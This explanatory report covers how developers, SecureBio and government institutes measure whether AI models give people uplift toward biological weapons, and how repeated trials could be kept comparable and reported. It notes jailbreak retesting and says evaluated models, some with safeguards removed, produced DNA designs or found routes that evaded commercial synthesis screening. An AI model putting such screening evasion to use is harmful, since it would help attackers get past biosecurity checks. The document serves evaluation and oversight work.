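Anthropic's Opus 4.5 card compares Opus 4.5 with Opus 4 and gives no trial results for Opus 4.1 or Sonnet 4.5, which came out in between. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* is an addendum to the Claude 4 card, and its biology part consists of rule-out and automated tests. In February 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 again included human trials, one on virology protocols and another on creative biology.

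Anthropic can rely on an earlier assessment when it considers a new model no more capable than the one already assessed. If a trial of the more capable model was reassuring, the weaker one shouldn't need its own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, dated June 30, describes a model that doesn't advance the company's capability frontier, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, describes one that is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

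The argument depends on comparing the models at biology, because a model can be weaker overall but stronger in one field. The evidence on Opus 5's ability in biology is mixed. Zvi writes in *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on the card, that the model is less impressive on biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided the relevant training. But the biosecurity newsletter writer Matt (2026) reports in *Five Things* that Opus 5 beat Opus 4.8 on every life-science benchmark Anthropic ran.

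Results from one of the rerun tests became outdated quickly. SecureBio built the test to measure whether a model can design DNA that would both assemble correctly and get past the screening that DNA suppliers use. Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November could each meet one requirement or the other, but never both in the same design. According to *Section 2*, Mythos Preview could not meet both reliably. Matt reports that in July 2026, Opus 5 produced workable designs that evaded at least one screening method for 7 of 10 target pathogens, and did not meet Anthropic's standard for "low concern".

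Gradual change is easier to overlook. On SecureBio's creative biology questions, Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.41, Opus 4 scored 0.45, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 both scored 0.488, and Opus 4.5 scored 0.524. Each step is smaller than the margins of 0.08 to 0.10 that Anthropic's card for Opus 4 gives for the first two scores, but the total rise is 0.11. In 2025 Anthropic treated a score on par with Sonnet 3.7's as weak evidence against danger, and warned that this kind of reasoning could hide that a model had crossed an important threshold.

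Human grading has also limited what can be learned from these series. Anthropic had expert graders compare models' answers to 33 questions about biological weapons with those of experts tested in the summer of 2024. Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7 each beat the tested experts on 18 questions, and Opus 4 beat them on 17. Anthropic considers these scores unreliable because of the human grading, so they can't be used to confirm or contradict the increase in the novice trial.

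### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In January 2024 OpenAI reported one of the first large uplift trials, in which 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students used either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. On a 10-point scale, participants with GPT-4 scored higher for accuracy, by 0.88 among experts and 0.25 among students, and for completeness, by 0.82 and 0.41, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The experts with model access used a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests, so a later trial with the ordinary product would not have been comparable.

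Eighteen months later, the Future of Life Institute found no uplift trial to list for OpenAI. OpenAI's published practice in 2026 is to test the model, classify it and test the safeguards. It treated all three *GPT-5.6* models as "High" in biology and chemistry, which triggers additional safeguards, and repeated the classification when it updated two of them in August.

In its *GPT-5.6 August update*, OpenAI tests one release at two reasoning settings. It measures capabilities at maximum effort, to find the upper limit, and ordinary safety, such as refusals of disallowed content, at the lowest setting, because that is how most people use the models. Developers can keep a rule like this for years even as the settings change.

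OpenAI also tested its new model against old jailbreaks (tricks for getting around safeguards) that had worked in earlier testing, then against new ones generated by its latest automated attackers, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*. The old jailbreaks work like anchor tasks, because if the new model failed on one, that would show that a safeguard had weakened. The newer attacks are more realistic but less useful for measuring change, because the attackers improve too.

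Once a developer treats a whole family of models as High, another uplift trial has little effect on its decisions unless it tests for the next threshold up. Testing safeguards is then a better use of a few weeks before launch. The drawback is that OpenAI knows how its models' test scores have changed since 2024 but has published no matching series on what people can do with the models.

Matt reports that Google DeepMind, in a July 2026 account of its biosecurity work, says it runs randomized trials of whether Gemini helps people who want to cause harm. The company also mentions expert probing and more than 15 partnerships with governments and biosecurity organizations. Published results are scarcer, and Zvi complains in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro mentions tests from which the company learned a lot but doesn't give the results. Unpublished trials may still guide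 the company's decisions, but they can't serve as the first round of a public series.

### SecureBio's tests before release

SecureBio's work for OpenAI is the clearest example of an outside group running the same biology tests on successive models. SecureBio tested versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to 9, 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the next flagship, which OpenAI released to a limited group of organizations on June 26. OpenAI switched off its biological content filters for both assessments.

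| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5, April version | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting in virology laboratories | 52.0% | About 54% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard molecular biology methods | 56.2% | About 60% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work with pathogens of high concern | 64.7% | No record, but above every expert tested |
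| World-Class Bio | Knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 53.2% | 68% |

The percentages for Sol come from runs without Codex, OpenAI's software that lets a model carry out longer tasks. On the other three tests, Sol scored higher than any other model SecureBio had tested.

Even this careful series is inconsistent about GPT-5.5's score on World-Class Bio. SecureBio says Sol scored about nine points higher than GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. But the version of GPT-5.5 it tested in April scored 53.2%, almost 15 points below Sol. OpenAI may have improved GPT-5.5 before release, or SecureBio may have used different software in the later comparison. Anyone who plots progress from these reports needs to choose one version of each model and say which.

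Refusals cause larger problems. GPT-5.4 scored 57.2% on World-Class Bio counting only the questions it answered, above the 53.2% of the April version of GPT-5.5. But GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions, and counting those as wrong lowers its score to about 48% and reverses the order of the two models. Leaving out refusals comes closer to measuring what the model knows, though it inflates the score of a model that refuses the hardest questions. Counting them as wrong comes closer to what an ordinary user would get.

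A model can refuse a request and still help the user. On some computer tasks, the April version of GPT-5.5 declined to help and then submitted a partly correct answer, or offered a harmless alternative that met much of the original goal. Graders who automatically give zero to any answer that begins with a refusal would miss this help.

SecureBio partly avoids the problem by also testing "railfree" versions, which have no trained tendency to refuse. On the DNA screening task, the railfree version of Sol set a new record by finding a known but inconvenient way around one commercial screening system in most attempts. The version intended for release refused the task outright.

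Several of SecureBio's rules help keep its tests useful when they are reused. SecureBio says it keeps a set of tasks that no outside organization sees, and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the shared tasks. If a model does much better on the shared ones, the answers may have leaked. It also puts recognizable marker text in its tasks so that staff can search for leaked copies, and forbids companies to train on any of them. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe the aim as turning separate projects into something closer to an ecosystem of tests.

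All of these tests measure the model's own performance, but uplift is how much a person gains from using it. *AIs are expert-level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the virology test in 2025. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, novices who could use o3 and similar models scored only 27.7% on a subset of the questions. Sol scored 10 points higher than o3, but these results don't show how much of that improvement, if any, would carry over to a novice using it.

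After working with Sol, SecureBio's own experts also concluded that it gave experts meaningful uplift but still needed human judgment. Their opinion is useful because they know the field, and three of them spent about 22 hours with GPT-5.5. However, they had no control arm.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models since November 2023, longer than most of the programs described here. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarizes work on more than 30 systems released up to October 2025. For biology, AISI has a private set of more than 280 open-ended questions, on which people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38%. Models first beat that score in early 2024, and the best now score up to about 61%, which is 60% higher in relative terms.

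Biology experts scored 44% on questions about fixing failed experiments, while the best models score about 83%, so these questions can measure little further progress. Models took longer to beat experts on questions with photographs of laboratory work, first doing so in mid-2025.

AISI's trial of protocol writing comes closer to measuring uplift. Non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus, using either frontier AI models or the internet alone. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high with AI (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). In its model-only protocol tests, AISI uses a 10-point scale, where a score below 5 means the protocol lacks an essential component. It has tried some of the protocols in a laboratory to validate the scale.

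The interval is narrow enough to rule out a negligible effect on this task, but the report doesn't give the number of participants or the control arm's success rate. The same odds ratio can mean very different gains depending on that rate.

| Feasible protocols without AI | With AI, if the odds are 4.7 times as high | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

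AISI says less about its wet-lab studies. It reports that novices with an AI model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Without a success rate for controls, the first finding doesn't show uplift. The second may reflect motivation, because participants chose how much to use the model. In the Active Site trial, heavier users did not do significantly better at cell culture. AISI says it aims to publish more of this work.

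The report's charts show the best result so far at each date, so the line never falls, even if a new model does worse than an earlier one. This suits a government that wants to know what the most capable system can do. The report isn't designed to compare models, so it is less useful for attributing a change in results to a particular model or its safeguards.

AISI also cites outside estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to eight months. If the lag is four months, an open-weight model of similar ability would, on average, be available before uplift trials run every six months produced a result.

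According to Matt, AISI and its US counterpart published a joint early assessment of the open-weight model Kimi K3 in July 2026. The assessment covered cyberattacks rather than biology, but it shows that two governments can test the same released model together and compare it with others on one scale. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a set of 41 software vulnerabilities, compared with 76.2% for the best US models.

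The UK added £120 million to AISI's funding in October 2026, which could pay for a larger biology program. But the government has not announced a series of uplift trials, and the new AI Biosecurity Lab will start with detection and countermeasures.

### The United States and the European Union

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, took over from the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. It tests models that companies choose to share. Before releasing Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave CAISI access to the model for a week, including at least two or three days of expert probing. CAISI looked at whether the model could suggest accurate protocols and new ideas for biological threats.

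A week is too short for a trial with novices, but CAISI could still contribute to a standing protocol by using that week to give every new model the same questions, with the same experts where possible. Continuity would be difficult because CAISI's director resigned after three months, and Matt wrote in July 2026 that the administration had left the post empty.

The EU comes closest to setting a timetable. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is voluntary, but companies can sign it to show they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories assess their most advanced models before putting them on the market and run lighter tests at points they set in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. They also send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless, for instance, the model hasn't changed or a better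 one is about to replace it.

The code lists human uplift studies as one possible method, alongside question sets, expert probing and simulations, so a company can meet the six-month deadline with automated tests alone.

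## What must stay confidential and what can still be reported

AISI published an odds ratio for its protocol-writing trial without the number of participants or the control arm's success rate. Assuming arms of equal size and one protocol per person, the ratio's confidence interval would fit a trial with about 150 people per arm if 20% of controls succeeded, or about 390 if 5% did. Another team wouldn't know which of these trials to repeat.

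Some secrecy is unavoidable. Teams keep four kinds of information confidential, and each causes a different problem for the next round of measurement.

| Secret | Whom the secrecy protects | Effect on the next round |
|---|---|---|
| Test tasks and answers | Everyone who relies on later results, which a leak would distort | A new team can't obtain the old tasks, so it has no anchors |
| Unreleased models | The developer's business, and the public if the version has no safeguards | Researchers can't use the old model as a comparison arm |
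| Hazardous outputs and transcripts | The public | Outsiders can't regrade old answers or replay old questions |
| Governments' threat information | Intelligence sources and the public | Outsiders can't tell why a task or threshold changed |

When a government keeps information about threats secret, an unchanged uplift measurement can look like a change. If the government learns of a new terrorist group and lowers its alarm threshold from 20 percentage points of uplift to 10, a model that provides 15 points would be rated acceptable one year and dangerous the next. The government can prevent this confusion by publishing the measured uplift separately from its risk judgment and announcing when it changes the threshold, even if it can't say why.

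Developers keep information secret for commercial as well as safety reasons, and "withheld for security" could refer to either. A report should give the reason for each omission, partly because some reasons stop applying sooner than others. A team can publish a harmless task after retiring it, but instructions for making a dangerous virus may have to stay secret indefinitely.

### Harmless tasks, and a custodian for the others

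The simplest solution is to use tasks that are safe to publish, as Active Site did. Hong and colleagues also chose tasks that didn't form one continuous process, so nobody practiced making a virus from start to finish.

This allowed the team to publish its success thresholds, analysis plan and code. The paper's data statement doesn't list the chat transcripts, but SecureBio and RAND researchers were able to study them along with the notebooks.

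*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) points out that a harmless substitute may be easier or harder than the real task. This is a serious problem for estimating absolute risk, but it matters less for comparing rounds, because every round uses the same substitute.

Written tasks about real pathogens are often too dangerous to publish, so an independent custodian could keep the tasks, marking guides and old answers between rounds and lend them to approved teams. Otherwise the series of measurements might end when the original team breaks up.

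SecureBio already does part of the custodian's job for its own private tests. It runs them itself, doesn't give companies the solutions and reports only overall scores, so that developers can't train their models for particular tasks. In a repeated trial, overall scores wouldn't be enough for outsiders to link rounds through anchor tasks, because linking requires each participant's result on each task. The custodian would have to do the linking itself and publish the converted scores.

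The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* suggests that impartial bodies, including government institutes, could hold test data that nobody else sees. It warns that evaluators may have to withhold a large proportion of their questions, because developers can use published questions to generate similar training material.

A government institute may last longer than a small nonprofit, but a new government could change its priorities. Keeping a second copy abroad would be safer. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has members from nine countries and the European Union, so a partner institute could hold the copy if the law allowed it.

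### Access to models

Evaluators often get an unreleased model for only a few days. SecureBio had GPT-5.5 for one week. If eight-week trials start every six months, a model from one round has to remain available for 34 weeks to serve as the comparison in the next. The access agreement should therefore state how long the developer will keep that exact version available, who may use it, whether the safeguards are off and what the evaluator may publish.

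The Frontier Model Forum (2025) accepts that outside assessments can help confirm developers' safety claims, which gives companies a reason to sign such agreements. Evaluators still have to trust the company about what they are testing. SecureBio received several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported results for the one "stated to be the representative launch candidate". If the company changes the model after the test, the results apply to a version the public never used.

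Models without safeguards need the strictest controls, because a stolen copy would answer anyone's questions. An evaluator can use such a model on the developer's servers without receiving a copy. SecureBio asks for access to versions without filters or safety training and says in its reports if the access was too limited to judge the model properly.

### Cleared graders and review before publication

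Graders who read plans for making a dangerous virus need vetting, and perhaps a security clearance. This leaves fewer experts to choose from, which makes it harder to have two people mark the same plan or to replace someone who leaves. A team could give each grader only one section of a plan, but then nobody would judge whether the whole plan works.

Requiring participants to have clearance would do more damage. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed practitioners who warned that people with clearance may know much more about the subject than a likely attacker. If they all come from one organization, they may also help one another. A trial of novices therefore needs a task that people without clearance are allowed to see.

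Advarra, a company that provides ethics review, approved Active Site's protocol and every amendment. Ethics boards mainly protect participants. A separate advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered whether the published results could help an attacker, and authorized publication.

Two of the funders had seats on that board but no authority over the trial's design. If a later series can't keep funders off its board, it should at least set limits on the board's power before round 1 begins. Reviewers should have a deadline for comments and should explain every cut in writing.

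Developers who see SecureBio's reports before publication can point out confidential business information, but they have no authority to remove results because the results are unfavorable. When SecureBio withholds something, it says whether the omission affects its conclusions.

### Sealed preregistration

A team cannot publish its plan in advance if the plan contains secret tasks, but it can deposit the plan with a third party before the trial starts. In an example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer registers with an outside body that a score below 60% will count as strong evidence against a dangerous ability.

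The team can also publish the plan's cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file. The same file always gives the same code, but nobody can work backwards from the code to the file or, in practice, create a different file with the same code. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 64-character code that begins 2cf24dba for the word "hello" and 185f8db3 for "Hello".

A sealed preregistration works like this:

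1. The team writes its plan and adds a long string of random characters to the file.
2. It publishes the fingerprint in a dated public registry.
3. After the trial, it gives the file to a reviewer or publishes it.
4. The reviewer calculates the fingerprint again. If it matches, the team hasn't changed the plan since registering it.

The random characters prevent outsiders from guessing the file's contents. If the file contained only a sentence naming one of 50 viruses and one of 100 thresholds, an outsider could try all 5,000 combinations on a laptop in less than a second.

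The team should seal the tasks, marking guide and analysis plan as separate files, so that it can publish the analysis plan after round 1 while keeping the tasks secret. If the task file has the same fingerprint in round 2, outsiders can tell that its wording is identical without seeing it. Correcting even a comma changes the fingerprint, so the team should leave the file unchanged and record any corrections separately.

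A dishonest team could seal ten plans with different thresholds and later open the most convenient one. A registry can prevent this by numbering each team's plans and requiring the team to show all of them to a reviewer. A fingerprint also doesn't show that a plan is sensible or that the team followed it. A careful team would therefore publish the fingerprint and deposit the plan with a third party, who can read it and object before the trial begins.

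### What the STREAM standard asks for

STREAM is a standard for reporting how developers test AI models for chemical and biological risks. McCaslin and colleagues revised it after comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. It has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Examples of what a report should include |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The kind of attacker, the scores that would indicate danger or safety, and a sample question |
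| Test construction and grading | The number of questions, who wrote the answers and how well graders agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, active safeguards, prompts and tools |
| Model performance | Average scores, margins of error and the number of runs |
| Baseline | Who the human participants were and how well they did |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it and any serious disagreements |

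A report earns one point for satisfying a criterion and half a point for partly satisfying it. Points are given for clear reporting, so a badly designed test can get full marks if the developer describes it fully. Information counts only if it is in the report itself, so that readers don't have to search elsewhere.

Developers can withhold sensitive details without losing points. For example, they can black out the name of the pathogen in a sample question. For other details, they must say that they gave the information to an independent party, such as a government institute, and include a statement from that party. This would suit a repeated trial well, because the independent party could confirm in each round that the hidden tasks and thresholds had not changed.

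The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks and doesn't score uplift trials. An appendix offers provisional advice on trials, based on interviews with people who have run them. It advises researchers to explain how they chose the task, how they defined and recruited groups such as "novices", and what they did to prevent cheating. It also advises them to report what size of effect the trial could detect, what training in using AI participants had, and which models, safeguards and tools the trial used.

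The appendix also recommends reporting guidelines from medicine, including CONSORT, which Active Site followed. None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers what the developer has changed since it last ran the same test, an omission that matters for a series.

### How three model reports compared with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three company reports that predate it. OpenAI's report on o3 at least partly met 11 of the 20 relevant criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro at most 5 of 19.

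The reports met more criteria together than any did alone. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, so the companies could have improved by copying one another. On the Virology Capabilities Test, for example, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only the other two companies gave human scores.

None of the reports met the remaining seven criteria. They lacked sample questions and full details of elicitation, and they did not clearly state which results would have changed their conclusions. Reed and colleagues suggest that the companies may have worried about helping attackers, leaking test questions or revealing commercially valuable methods.

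The comparison also showed how a test's format can hide progress. On a multiple-choice version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested them on a harder version that required finding every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but a reader could still have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

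All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and some of their scores required judgment. Two of them usually scored each test independently before the group settled disagreements, and the researchers invited the companies to comment. They didn't score uplift trials, so their scores don't show how well Anthropic reported its trial with novices.

These scores describe reporting in spring 2025. Reed and colleagues recommended repeating the exercise on newer models, but nobody seems to have published later STREAM scores. The closest substitute is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment and Anthropic first overall. It grades companies' safety work more broadly, so it can't show whether they have filled the gaps Reed and colleagues found.

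A new working group may produce a better template for comparing results. *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice* (2026) describes this project by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and Concordia AI, which includes evaluators from China, the EU, the UK and the US. The group plans to identify what evaluators must hold constant and what they must report. But members are allowed to share only public information, so the group can't pass secret tasks between teams. NTI also notes that good reporting can show how two methods differ but can't establish that both measure the same thing.

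### Should researchers publish their full methods?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* divides information into three levels. The public would learn the research question, the general method, the kind of participants and the main findings. Trusted experts would also see detailed methods, including those of uplift studies, and descriptions of the threat. Only those responsible for preventing harm, such as the developer and relevant government agencies, would learn about specific weaknesses in a model.

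The case for this caution is strong. Researchers use uplift trials to find where beginners fail and what help gets them past those points. An attacker could therefore learn from a full report where to expect trouble and which model to ask. Nobody can recall a report once it is published, and a detail that was useless to a novice in 2025 might be enough for a novice with a better model. Publishing the tasks could also spoil them for the next round.

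The case for openness is that companies shouldn't be the only judges of their own products. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck, which hid worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years, exposing many patients to heart risks. Honest teams also make mistakes. The Active Site trial overcounted the people who had the right materials, and the error came to light only because outsiders could check the notebooks. An unnoticed error can be dangerous if it leads a developer to weaken its safeguards.

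The researchers who corrected the Active Site figures didn't need the notebooks to be public. Their work supports giving independent critics access and letting them publish their conclusions, which can be done while keeping hazardous details secret.

The Forum's general rule against publishing uplift methods is too broad. Active Site published its methods in detail, even though the Forum was one of its funders. This was reasonable because the tasks were harmless. The decision to publish methods should depend more on how dangerous the particular task is than on the type of study.

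According to the Forum, some experts want developers to be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Outsiders need to check such a claim, and if it is true, there is less sensitive information to reveal. The Forum adds that researchers who find a dangerous ability may choose to publish only the overall level of risk. If a team followed both practices across a series of evaluations, readers would get detailed results while models seemed safe, but only an overall risk level once uplift rose. The team should therefore decide before the first round which numbers it will publish regardless of the result.

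### The smallest useful public record

Readers can compare two rounds without seeing the tasks if each report contains these facts:

| What to publish | What readers can check |
|---|---|
| How many people the team assigned to each arm and how many succeeded, or average scores with their standard deviations | The size of the uplift and its margin of error |
| Fingerprints of the task file and marking guide, the pass threshold and the time limit | Whether the test changed |
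| Eligibility rules and scores on a standard test of AI skills | Whether the participants changed |
| Which tools the control arm could use, and how many controls used AI anyway | Whether the baseline changed |
| The exact model version, settings, tools and safeguards, and hours of user training | What the AI arm had |
| How the new graders marked a sample of old answers | Whether grading became stricter or more lenient |
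| The planned main comparison, any departures from the plan, and who checked the withheld details | Whether the team chose its result afterwards |

Some of this is already normal practice. Reflection described its planning trial and the trial's limitations without naming the virus. It has since begun wet-lab trials for more capable models, and a similar record of those trials would let others compare them with later trials.

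From the first row alone, a reader can judge whether a change in uplift is larger than chance would explain. If 15 of 75 controls and 30 of 75 AI users succeed in round 1, and 18 and 42 succeed in round 2, uplift rises from 20 percentage points to 32. The margin of error on that 12-point rise is about 21 points either way, so it could easily be due to chance. A reader who saw only the risk ratios, 2.0 and 2.3, couldn't have worked that out.
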